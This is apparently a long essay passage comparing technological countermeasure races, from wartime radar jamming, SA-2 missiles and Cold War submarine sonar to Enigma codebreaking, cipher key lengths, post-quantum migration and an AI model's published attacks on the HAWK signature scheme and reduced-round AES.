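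British operators also jammed the commentary and broadcast false instructions to the German pilots. During a raid on Ludwigshafen in November 1943, they persuaded most of the fighters to land, and only one of the 83 bombers failed to return. The Germans overcame much of the jamming by transmitting at higher power. False orders depended on surprise and became less useful with repetition. Bomber Command shortened its attacks to 26 minutes or less, so that fighters sent to the wrong place had little time to reach the bombers.

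The Germans also switched their radar to wavelengths the foil did not cover, according to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam 1965-1973*, a US Air Force history that looks back at this campaign. The main new airborne set, the SN-2, used a wavelength of over 3 metres instead of about half a metre, so the existing strips hardly affected it.

In January 1944 Bomber Command lost 6.1 per cent of its sorties to Berlin and 7.2 per cent of those to three other cities. On 30 March it sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 94 of them, almost 12 per cent. Poor planning contributed, as the bombers flew a straight leg of nearly 250 miles past two fighter beacons, in moonlight and without a large diversion. But the trend was already clear. A week later Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, told the Air Ministry that the command's tactical innovations were "practically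 exhausted" and asked for fighters to protect his bombers.

Losses fell again later in the year, after American fighters had won control of the air by day and the Allied armies had approached the German border. In October 1944, 0.65 per cent of the aircraft sent on two huge raids on Essen were lost, according to a later part of the Government of Canada history. The defences could still inflict heavier losses on some nights, and in early November they shot down 28 of 749 bombers over Bochum. This second fall in losses came more from the general collapse of the German defences than from any new way of deceiving their radar.

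### Guided missiles over North Vietnam

On 24 July 1965, exactly 22 years after Window's first use, a Soviet-built SA-2 missile destroyed an American F-4 Phantom over North Vietnam and damaged the three aircraft flying with it. The missile was 35 feet long and flew at nearly four times the speed of sound. It could destroy an aircraft up to 17 nautical miles away by exploding within 150 to 200 feet of it.

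According to Nalty, a ground radar called Fan Song tracked both the aircraft and the missile, a computer calculated where the two should meet, and a transmitter steered the missile there by radio. The missile could not find its target unaided, so anything that interfered with the radar or interrupted the radio signal could make it miss.

The system's signals also revealed when a missile was being launched. Fan Song's operators doubled its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch to get a sharper picture, and the steering signal began within four seconds after launch. A receiver in the aircraft could detect both changes and warn the pilot, who then dived or made a climbing turn that the missile was going too fast to follow. Pilots could also approach below 3,000 feet, where the early version of Fan Song could not track a fast aircraft.

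The next table shows how many missiles the North Vietnamese fired for each aircraft they shot down with them.

| Year | Missiles fired | Aircraft shot down | Missiles per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 194 | 11 | 18 |
| 1966 | 1,096 | 31 | 35 |
| 1967 | 3,202 | 56 | 57 |
| 1968 | 322 | 3 | 107 |
| 1972 | 4,244 | 49 | 87 |

Another published version of this series has 1,966 missiles for 1966 and 96 aircraft for 1967, which changes the ratios for those years to 63 and 33. As a partial check, the online history *"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012) puts the totals up to April 1968 at 5,366 to 6,037 missiles and 115 to 128 aircraft, or about 47 missiles per aircraft. For 1965 to 1968, the series in the table gives 48 missiles per aircraft and the alternative version gives 40. The alternative version's total of 141 aircraft is also above the history's highest count of 128, and its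 figure of 1,966 missiles may be a copying error, since it repeats the year.

The table's series counts 4,814 missiles up to 1968, which is at least 550 too few, and some of the missing launches may belong to 1966. The ratio of 35 for that year is therefore uncertain, but on either version the missile became much less effective after 1965. The 1968 ratio is based on only three aircraft, so the apparent improvement by 1972 could easily be chance.

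The chance that any one missile would hit fell by two-thirds between 1965 and 1967, but the North Vietnamese fired so many more that missiles shot down five times as many aircraft in 1967 as in 1965. They had seven launch sites in July 1965 and 35 to 40 missile battalions by 1968.

### Jammers, radar hunters and the North Vietnamese replies

American forces began by jamming from a distance. Converted EB-66 bombers circled near the target and transmitted noise on the frequencies of the enemy's radars. Noise weakens with distance, so the aircraft needed to be close, but the missiles made that dangerous. By late 1965, new missile sites had forced an older Marine Corps jammer, the EF-10B, to stay too far from most inland targets to be useful.

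The Air Force then mounted small jammers in pods under the wings of the fighter-bombers themselves. Pilots flew in set formations so that the noise from several aircraft overlapped. *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel* (Barker, 1994) describes another answer, a small group of fighters modified to find and attack missile sites. The Wild Weasels flew their first strikes in December 1965 and later carried a Navy missile, the Shrike, that homed on radar transmissions. A Fan Song crew under attack could save its radar by switching it off, but any missile the radar was guiding would then lose its instructions, so a Shrike could protect the bombers even when it hit nothing.

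The North Vietnamese found several ways to avoid giving a warning:

- **Borrowed tracking.** Other radars followed the approaching aircraft while Fan Song stayed ready but silent. Its operators switched it on only when the target was in range, and went straight to the faster pulse rate, so pilots no longer heard the tell-tale change.
- **Optical sights.** From 1968 operators could track an aircraft by eye through a sight on the radar, down to about 1,000 feet. Jamming could not affect the sight, though cloud could. One site could transmit to draw the pilots' attention while another fired without using its tracking radar.
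- **Decoys and movement.** Crews built false sites, turned their radars on at random, and moved whole battalions between prepared positions.
- **A new frequency.** By December 1972 some missile sites had radars modified to work outside the bands that the Americans jammed most heavily.

Overall loss rates suggest that the Americans still gained a slight advantage. *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White, 2014) reports one aircraft lost to any cause for every 591 sorties in 1967, and one for every 777 between May and October 1972. An earlier historian, John T. Smith, had found the opposite trend, with sorties per loss falling from 650 to 555. White's figures are better supported because he recalculated the rates from declassified reports and a list of individual losses. But they do not isolate the effect of jamming, because aircraft, bombs and tactics also changed between the two campaigns.

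### What the loss figures leave out

Aircraft that flew low to avoid the SA-2 came within range of guns, many of which the North Vietnamese had placed around the missile sites for this purpose. Nalty reports that machine guns and light cannon, up to 57 millimetres in calibre, accounted for 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965. Not all of those aircraft were avoiding missiles, and the campaign was more than four months old when a missile first hit an aircraft, but the guns became more dangerous as pilots flew lower. In a memoir quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Merrill McPeak, a former head of the US Air Force, wrote that the compromises needed to deal with missiles had left aircraft more exposed to both guns and enemy fighters.

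HistoryNet puts the SA-2's share of American aircraft losses over North Vietnam below 6 per cent. The yearly series suggests a higher share, since 56 losses to the SA-2 in 1967 would be 17 per cent of the 321 aircraft that White counts for that year. Neither figure includes aircraft that were shot down by guns partly because of the missiles.

Missiles also reduced what the surviving aircraft could do. A jamming pod weighed up to 200 pounds and took up space that could have held bombs or fuel. Wild Weasels and EB-66s needed crews, maintenance and tanker aircraft, and the EB-66 force in Southeast Asia grew to 37 aircraft by May 1968. The Americans needed the pods and support aircraft even on days when the North Vietnamese fired nothing, because commanders could not know in advance which days those would be.

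The number of missiles fired per aircraft shot down is also a poor guide to how well the countermeasures worked. A battery could fire several missiles at one target, five seconds apart, and firing more of them would raise the ratio even if each attack was just as likely to succeed. HistoryNet reports that 45 per cent of launches failed, so many missiles would have been wasted even without American countermeasures.

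The ratio is a better measure of the defenders' costs. Nalty values the first Phantom lost at 2 million dollars. At 18 missiles per aircraft, the defenders would have broken even on a Phantom if each missile cost about 110,000 dollars. At 87 missiles per aircraft, they would have broken even at about 23,000 dollars each, but a large guided missile probably cost more than that. Judged only by the aircraft it destroyed, the SA-2 was no longer worth its cost, although the Soviet Union supplied the missiles. To make up the difference, the missiles would have had to help the guns shoot down more aircraft and reduce the number of bombs that American aircraft carried.

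Bomber Command's loss rates similarly understate how much the German defences limited its operations. In February 1944 it lost 9.5 per cent of the aircraft it sent to Leipzig. It then turned to cities in southern Germany, and its losses on the next three targets were between 1.5 and 4.6 per cent. Losses fell largely because Bomber Command stayed away from Berlin, which it attacked in force only once more that winter. Webster and Frankland conclude that the Germans had by then won the Battle of Berlin.

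## Listening for submarines, from the Cold War to AI sonar

Countermeasures to wartime radar took from a few days to a little over a year. The US Navy's lead in detecting Soviet submarines by sound lasted about twenty years. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a Navy-sponsored history, dates it from 1960 to 1980. The two navies never fought, so the lead can't be measured by loss rates. The evidence is how well American forces could find and follow Soviet submarines in peacetime, and it comes mostly from American officers and officials.

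The lead grew out of a problem the Americans created for themselves with Nautilus, their first nuclear-powered submarine. In 1955 it defeated almost every method they had developed since the war for finding and attacking submarines. It never had to come near the surface for air, and it could outrun the homing torpedoes of the day. The Soviet Union would soon have similar boats. But Nautilus was loud. The pumps that cooled its reactor ran whenever the reactor was producing power, whereas a diesel submarine makes most of its noise when it runs its engines to recharge its batteries.

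### How passive sonar picks out a steady tone

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. Passive sonar only receives sound, so it does not warn the target, but other noise in the sea makes the target hard to detect. A long row of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, can exclude noise from most directions. The row has to be long because low-frequency sounds, which travel farthest, have long wavelengths.

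The sonar can also separate sounds by frequency. Water flowing over the hull and bubbles forming at the propeller make a broad mixture of frequencies that resembles the background. Pumps, generators and gears make steady tones, each at its own frequency, and the propeller makes another at the rate its blades turn. If background noise is spread evenly over a band 100 hertz wide and a tone fits within a tenth of a hertz, a filter that passes only that tenth removes 99.9 per cent of the noise and none of the tone. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio a thousandfold. Averaging over time helps further. The noise in the narrow band fluctuates around some level, and a tone raises that level. A longer average smooths out more of the fluctuation, so it can reveal a weaker tone.

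In the deep ocean, differences in temperature and pressure create a layer called the deep sound channel, which traps sound and carries it very long distances. Sound that spreads in every direction weakens with the square of the distance, but in the channel it spreads mainly horizontally, so it weakens roughly in proportion to the distance.

This also makes quieting more effective against sensors in the channel. If a submarine's tone becomes 100 times weaker, sonar's detection range falls by a factor of 10 in open water but about 100 in the channel, ignoring the sound that the water absorbs. A boat in the channel that was detectable from 3,000 miles away would then be detectable from only 30.

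### SOSUS and the American lead

The Navy placed its Sound Surveillance System, SOSUS, in this channel. It laid the first test array off the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 it had arrays along both American coasts and off Hawaii. Each was a line of 40 hydrophones, 1,000 feet long, on a cable that ran to a station on shore. In early experiments, the arrays detected the broad noise of surface ships from about 100 miles. Once engineers added narrow filters, the same arrays could sometimes detect a submarine across an entire ocean.

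SOSUS usually gave an area, sometimes a very large one, rather than an exact position. Aircraft or submarines then had to search that area, and they often ended up chasing merchant ships or marine life. Even so, from then on the Navy needed only enough aircraft and submarines to follow up contacts, rather than enough to watch a whole stretch of ocean.

From the late 1960s, Soviet missile submarines of the Yankee class had to pass through these barriers to get within range of the United States. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, met them there and followed them, sometimes for the whole patrol. Cote cites a declassified report that USS Batfish trailed a Yankee in the Atlantic in the spring of 1978. If the American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Yankee again. In a war, the Americans would have tried to sink the Yankees before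 they could launch their missiles.

American submarines became quieter over the same years, partly because of SOSUS. Their designers tried to build boats that the network could not detect, while the network's engineers tried to detect them. When a worn pump on an American boat became noisy, SOSUS often picked it up.

The Soviet Navy improved its submarines in several other ways before it made them quiet.

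| Soviet submarines | In service from | Main change | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee, Victor and Charlie | 1968 | New generation of nuclear boats, still loud | Lead held, and by some measures grew |
| Alfa | 1970 | Top speed of 41 knots | Threatened American torpedoes, not sonar |
| Delta | 1973 | Missiles with ranges of 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles | No need to cross the SOSUS barriers |
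| Victor III | 1978 | Much quieter machinery | Detection depended mainly on low-frequency propeller tones |
| Akula | Mid-1980s | Quieter propeller as well | Could evade SOSUS |

The Soviet Alfa submarine probably helped the US Navy more than it helped the Soviet Navy. A torpedo needs to be about 50 per cent faster than a fleeing submarine to catch it, and American analysts first estimated the Alfa's speed at 45 knots. In response, the US Navy began a large programme of torpedo improvements. The Soviet Union built only six Alfas, so the improvements were mostly useful against the slower submarines that made up the rest of its fleet.

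### The Delta class, which stayed near home

A Delta could hit the United States from the Barents Sea, next to its own base. SOSUS could still detect a loud submarine crossing the Atlantic, but the most important Soviet submarines no longer had to cross it. The Soviet Union deployed 42 Deltas, mostly in waters that Western analysts called bastions, where attack submarines, ships and aircraft protected them. Cote does not establish that SOSUS was the reason for the longer-range missile, which would have been attractive anyway.

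American technical experts had predicted that the Delta submarine would be quiet. It was not, and one official later told Congress that "we lost a lot of credibility" as a result. The Delta avoided the sensors by changing location, much as U-boats had avoided radar by staying submerged.

The Americans answered with a plan to send attack submarines into the bastions at the start of a war. This was much harder than following a Yankee across the Atlantic. Shallow water has no deep sound channel, so detection ranges were shorter, and nearly every published analysis doubted that the plan would work. But the Soviet Navy behaved as if it would. From the mid-1970s its exercises focused increasingly on protecting missile submarines, keeping its best attack submarines near home and away from Western shipping. At least three times in the 1980s, the US Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea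 within days, partly to encourage Soviet fears of an attack on the bastions. The Americans therefore kept a large residual advantage after the Deltas had escaped SOSUS.

### The Victor III and the Akula

American planners had been predicting quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, and had been wrong so often that the Victor III surprised them. It entered service in 1978, but the Navy did not realize how quiet it was until 1981. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, told Congress that "we had misjudged" its noise.

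Watkins added that long hydrophone arrays towed behind ships and submarines had detected the Victor III every time, because they covered the low frequencies its propeller produced. Cote infers that Soviet engineers had quieted the machinery but not yet the propeller. They had probably mounted the machinery on rafts that isolated its vibrations from the hull, as the Americans had done in the Thresher class about eighteen years earlier.

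To quiet its propellers, the Soviet Union needed blades with a complex, swept-back shape. The Japanese company Toshiba supplied computer-controlled milling machines that could cut them, and the Akula combined the new propeller with the quieter machinery. The Akula's remaining tones were weaker than its broadband noise, which left very little for a narrow filter to pick out. That broadband noise was about as low as that of older American attack submarines still in service, though the newest American boats remained quieter.

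One participant in the hunts for Akulas told Cote that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and follow one submarine. The hunters now relied on brief, irregular sounds to first detect a submarine, then sent aircraft or helicopters to the spot before it could move far. In 1986 Admiral Kinnaird McKee, who was in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, predicted that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything".

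### Why quieting took so long

About twenty years passed between the completion of the first SOSUS network and the first Soviet submarine that was hard to detect. One possible reason is that the Soviet Navy did not know how easily its submarines could be detected. To hide this, the Americans restricted access to SOSUS data, and crews following up a contact used only passive sensors so that the submarine would not notice them. Aircrews practised on fishing trawlers, whose engines sounded like those of a diesel submarine.

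John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, undid much of this secrecy by selling secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Cote argues that the Walker ring showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were, and that this explains why they moved to defend them in bastions. Walker's information may also have prompted the quieting programme. His first deliveries came about ten years before the Victor III went to sea, which is roughly the time needed to design and build a new submarine. But the Soviet Navy's reasons for its choices are poorly documented, so the timing is only suggestive.

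Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans had openly discussed their lead. In 1965 Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told a House committee that American submarines were so much quieter than Soviet ones because engineers had examined every machine, mounting and pipe. He said there was no secret technology and "no real magic". He also doubted that they would have made such progress without accurate measurements of their own submarines' noise. The Soviet Navy could have known it was behind without knowing by how much, or which machines to fix first.

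Quieting was also expensive. When the American attack submarine Gurnard was noisier than expected, investigators found no fault in the design but many small imperfections in suppliers' parts, which took strict and costly inspection to fix. American designers also gave up several knots of speed to make submarines quieter. The Soviet Navy had less power to demand such work because its shipyards belonged to separate and influential ministries. Cost, rather than ignorance, explains why Russia's missile submarines were still louder than its quietest attack submarines in 2003, long after Walker's arrest.

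Because submarines serve for decades, the Soviet fleet took longer to become quiet. If a navy keeps each submarine for 30 years and replaces them at a steady rate, only a third of its fleet will be quiet ten years after the first quiet boat arrives. The Soviet generation that entered service from 1968 was designed before Walker began selling secrets, and many of those boats were still at sea in the 1980s. Slow replacement does not explain, however, why the original designs were loud.

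Ignorance probably best explains why the Soviet Union was late to start quieting its submarines, and cost probably best explains why progress was then slow and uneven. The Toshiba machines mattered only for the last stage, the Akula's quieter propeller, since the earlier Victor III already had quieter machinery.

### Whether AI will make the oceans transparent

The present dispute is mainly about ballistic-missile submarines, which nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack. If an enemy could find them all, it might be able to destroy them before they launched. Analysts have been predicting such detection for some time. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported former submariner Bryan Clark's forecast that new sensors and more computing power were making submarines much easier to detect. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge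 and colleagues, warned that the task of countering future detection "may be insuperable".

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. Satellites would detect faint ripples on the surface, quantum magnetometers would detect steel hulls from tens of kilometres away, and the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic would double as hydrophones. Hundreds of uncrewed vessels would carry other sensors. AI would combine the data continuously, so that several weak signals could add up to one confident detection. It would also learn how submarines behave and predict where they will go. Stupples calls this technically ambitious, because layers of water that differ in temperature and saltiness distort the signals.

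Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies in this debate and found that only using AI to process passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez's seminar summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, argues that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what now looks plausible, and that quantum sensors and better acoustic sensors do not address the factors that currently limit detection. For example, if noise in the sea is hiding a submarine, a more sensitive hydrophone picks up more of both.

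Large gains in magnetometer sensitivity produce much smaller gains in detection range. At a distance, a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the range, so a magnetometer 1,000 times as sensitive could detect the same boat from only 10 times as far away, even without interference from other magnetic sources.

Sanchez expects the gain from AI to be "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary". AI might be particularly useful for recognising the brief, irregular sounds that gave Akulas away, because filters tuned to a steady tone are poorly suited to them. But better processing and quieter submarines affect the same signal-to-noise ratio. If AI lets a sonar detect a sound half as strong, a submarine that halves its noise restores the original detection range. Sanchez based his assessment on algorithms in the unclassified literature, so secret naval systems could be better than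 he expects.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects protection to improve faster than detection and missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. One of his arguments is that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a network covers 20 million square kilometres, divided into 200,000 patches of 100 square kilometres. If each patch produces one false alarm every 1,000 days, the network produces 200 a day. Even if it also detects all ten submarines at sea each day, fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, AI would have to eliminate 95 per cent of the false alarms without missing a submarine.

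The trend in passive sonar also favours the submarine. Stefanick notes that detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better processing, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it studied. Navies are turning to active sonar as a result, but coatings on a submarine can absorb the pulses.

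Stefanick also argues that geography protects missile submarines. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, where they can install sensors, mines and underwater drones more easily than a distant enemy can. A new sensor is therefore likely to help guard these bastions before it helps search an ocean. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. It had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and would need them for many other tasks in a war.

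In the 1980s, Stefanick was also among the analysts who doubted the American plan to attack the bastions. The Soviet response to that plan suggests that a navy may give up a great deal to protect its submarines even if most of them would have survived. His conclusion also applies better to large fleets than to small ones. Britain and France each have four missile submarines, and an enemy that found the only one on patrol would have found the whole force at sea.

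Stefanick assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors at a similar pace. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes instead that one country gains a large lead in AI and uses it to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next. He estimates that such a country could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces within two to five years. The Cold War offers some support for this, since a navy can update sonar software much faster than it can replace its submarines. But a submarine fleet can also respond without new hulls. The Delta needed a new missile and a safer patrol area rather than a quieter boat. Stupples himself suggests decoy drones could confuse the sensors, and notes that some analysts expect submarines to operate deeper and more slowly.

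### What the Chinese 5 per cent figure assumes

In August 2025 a Chinese journal published a study, led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, of an AI system for hunting submarines. The system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would escape detection and attack.

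The result came from computer simulations. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), the system located its target in about 95 per cent of them, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys. Locating a submarine is only one part of destroying it. The chance of survival is

1 − *c* × *d* × *k*

where *c* is the chance that the hunters are searching the right area, *d* is the chance that they then locate the submarine, and *k* is the chance that their attack succeeds. With *d* at 95 per cent, survival falls to 5 per cent only if the hunters are always in the right place and never miss. If *c* were 50 per cent and *k* were 70 per cent, about 67 per cent of submarines would survive.

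Getting the hunters to the right place would require a large network. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, say that achieving the 5 per cent figure would require many connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on what each target sounds like. The US Navy spent years collecting such data by recording Soviet submarines. China is building a network of satellites, gliders, uncrewed boats and seabed sensors, but Black and Kaushal found no proof that it has developed and tested the parts well enough to achieve such results. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* also warns that publications sympathetic to China regularly promote unverified technical claims.

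China's ability to find submarines is still likely to improve. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's submarine force will get better at hunting other submarines over the next several years, and that China is rapidly acquiring more underwater drones. The simulation is weaker evidence of how well detection will work against an opponent who adapts, because the simulated submarines could use only the countermeasures that the programmers had given them.

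## Codebreaking and cipher design, from naval Enigma to AI cryptanalysis

The US Navy hid how well it could hear Soviet submarines, but even a fully informed Soviet Navy would have needed years to build quieter ones. A lead in codebreaking depends much more on secrecy, because the victim can often end it by changing a codebook or a machine. But the victim may see no reason to change, since reading an intercepted message leaves no trace. In the Battle of the Atlantic, the German and Allied navies each read some of the other's most important messages for months while believing its own were safe.

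### Two navies reading each other's messages

A cipher scrambles a message according to a secret setting, called the key, that the sender and receiver share. German U-boats used the Enigma, a machine that passed each letter through three rotating wheels, or rotors, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. The navy's operators chose three rotors from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders, and set each to one of 26 positions, which gave 17,576 combinations. With ten pairs of letters connected, the plugboard multiplied the possibilities by about 150 trillion, for a total of about 9 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try.

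Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, avoided trying every Enigma setting by guessing a stretch of the original text, often from a routine weather report. Machines called bombes then ran through the rotor settings and rejected those that contradicted the guess. They did not need to test every plugboard setting, which left about 5.9 million rotor settings to search. With the help of captured documents, Bletchley read U-boat messages through much of the second half of 1941.

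On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor to their Enigma machines, which multiplied the number of settings to search by 26. A new weather codebook had also just deprived Bletchley Park of its best guesses at the text of messages. Over the next ten months, Bletchley solved the keys for only three days of traffic. The blackout ended on 13 December, after British sailors recovered the new codebook from a sinking submarine, U-559. Using it, Bletchley discovered that U-boats sent their weather signals with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, where the machine worked like the old three-rotor one. Ordinary messages used the same settings for the other three rotors, so once Bletchley had solved a weather signal, it had only the 26 positions of the fourth rotor left to test.

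Another change of weather codebook, on 10 March 1943, again stopped Bletchley from reading naval Enigma. This time it found a substitute in the short signals U-boats sent when they sighted a convoy, and it was reading the traffic again after nine days.

Meanwhile the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading the cipher that British, American and Canadian forces used for convoys. A clerk looked up each word in a codebook to get a number, then added another number from a long table. If two messages used the same part of the table, a codebreaker could subtract one from the other and cancel the table out:

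(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*

Heavy traffic made such overlaps common. At its best the B-Dienst read about 80 per cent of the convoy messages it intercepted, though only about a tenth of them early enough to act on.

| Period | Allies reading Atlantic U-boat traffic | Germans reading convoy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February–13 December 1942 | Almost nothing | Much of it |
| 13 December 1942–10 March 1943 | Much of it, often late | Less until February, then much of it |
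| 10–19 March 1943 | Nothing | Much of it |
| 19 March–10 June 1943 | Much of it, often late | Much of it |
| After 10 June 1943 | Nearly all by the autumn | Very little |

The Allies replaced the convoy cipher in June 1943. They were slow to discover that the Germans were reading it, partly because the best evidence was in German messages, which Bletchley could not read for most of 1942. New codebooks then had to reach ships all over the world before any ship could use them.

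The value of these leads is harder to establish than their dates. U-boats sank far more ships in 1942 than in 1941, but many of those ships were sailing alone off the American coast, where Bletchley had no convoys to steer out of danger. The nine-day blackout is more suggestive, because during it U-boats found convoys HX 229 and SC 122 and sank 22 merchant ships. Germany's own decrypts had helped the U-boats get into position, so the two leads reinforced each other.

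### What it cost to hide the source

To keep their advantage, the Allies needed a plausible alternative explanation for each success. Before attacking a Mediterranean supply convoy they had located through decrypts, the British normally sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the enemy to see. In the Atlantic they mostly steered convoys around the U-boats, and the Germans could attribute the missed convoys to luck or radio direction-finding.

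Sometimes the British chose not to act on decrypts. In June 1941 decrypts gave the positions of the ships supplying German raiders and submarines. The Admiralty decided to leave two of them, Gedania and Gonzenheim, alone because the loss of every ship at once would look suspicious. Royal Navy vessels came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them anyway. A German inquiry cleared Enigma of blame. The British worried again in 1943, when American carrier groups used decrypts to hunt the tanker submarines, but the Germans were then blaming radar and their own Metox receivers for such losses. Historians have largely rejected the popular story that Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to protect the secret, since the decrypts did not clearly identify Coventry as the target in time.

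Acting on fewer decrypts can save more ships if it delays the enemy's next cipher change. In a hypothetical case, acting on every decrypt saves 60 ships a month, but the enemy changes his cipher after three months, so the total is 180. Acting on a third of them saves only 20 a month, but if the source then lasts two years, the total is 480. The Germans concluded so often that Enigma was secure that the Allies might have been able to act on more decrypts without losing the source. But the Allies could not have known that at the time, and one inquiry that convinced the Germans Enigma was broken would have been enough to end the lead.

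### Why longer keys favour the defender

In 1942 Germany gained ten months by making naval Enigma 26 times as much work to break. Modern ciphers can increase an attacker's work by far larger factors with almost no extra computation for the user. A key of *k* bits, each a 0 or a 1, has 2*ᵏ* possible values, so every added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. Someone who could test a trillion keys a second could try every key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit American cipher of 1977, in 20 hours. Trying every 128-bit key at the same rate would take about 10¹⁹ years.

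The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES and now protects most stored and transmitted data, scrambles its input in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40 per cent more computation, which the user hardly notices, but it multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸. If AI made computers a million times faster, adding 20 bits to the key would cancel the gain.

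This arithmetic applies only to an attacker who has to search. The naval Enigma had about 2⁷⁰ settings, some 12,000 times as many as DES, and Bletchley beat it because the bombe could ignore most of them. AES is a symmetric cipher, meaning both sides hold the same key. Designers of symmetric ciphers can add messy operations until no such shortcut is visible. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over an open line, and lets anyone check a digital signature that only one person could have made. It is more exposed because it needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other, and people have found only a few. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web, relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys.

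### Shortcuts, slow replacement and recorded traffic

In 2022 a public-key scheme called SIKE reached the fourth round of a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body. NIST wanted *post-quantum* algorithms, which would remain secure if someone built a large quantum computer. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru then found a mathematical shortcut that broke SIKE at full strength in about an hour. Longer keys could not fix this, because the time needed for the attack grew far too slowly with key size.

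Even when a better cipher exists, people are slow to adopt it. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes a similar delay with public-key methods in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later many had not moved, and the agency told them to save their money for post-quantum algorithms. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The NSA warns that devices on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

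Changing a cipher also does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. In the 1940s the United States stored thousands of encrypted Soviet telegrams. Soviet clerks had used some key pages twice, which let American codebreakers cancel out the key much as the B-Dienst had. The Soviet Union learned of the project by the end of the decade and could correct its procedures, but the Americans kept decrypting the old telegrams until 1980 and identified several spies from them.

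If a message must stay secret for *x* years, and its sender will take *y* years to change ciphers, the old cipher must remain unbroken for *x* + *y* years. If a hospital needs ten years of secrecy and five years to replace its systems, anyone who breaks its present cipher within fifteen years could expose records too early. Digital signatures differ because a forger who learns to fake them next year gains little from having recorded old ones, provided everybody has stopped trusting the old scheme by then.

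### Anthropic's attacks of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened form of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a computing cost of roughly $100,000 for each attack.

The signature scheme, HAWK, was a candidate in a later NIST competition. It used lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. The public key is a disguised version of a simple lattice, and anyone who can undo the disguise can sign as the owner. In 2025 two Dutch researchers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make undoing the disguise much easier, but nobody knew of one in HAWK. The model found one in about 60 hours of work. For the version called HAWK-512, the attack requires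 finding the shortest vectors of 257-dimensional lattices, whereas earlier attacks worked on a 1,024-dimensional one. The computation required still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security.

AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and the second attack reaches seven. Cryptographers attack shortened ciphers to measure the full cipher's security margin. The best earlier attack, from 2013, searched for matches in an enormous table of partial results, which required guessing nine bytes of key information. The model devised a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attack no longer had to try that byte's 256 possible values. The fingerprint was slow to compute, and the attack needed further tricks to run 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

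| Target | Earlier cost | New cost | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes, in a few hours |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | At most 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | At most 2¹⁸² | No |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁸⁹ to 2⁹¹ | No |

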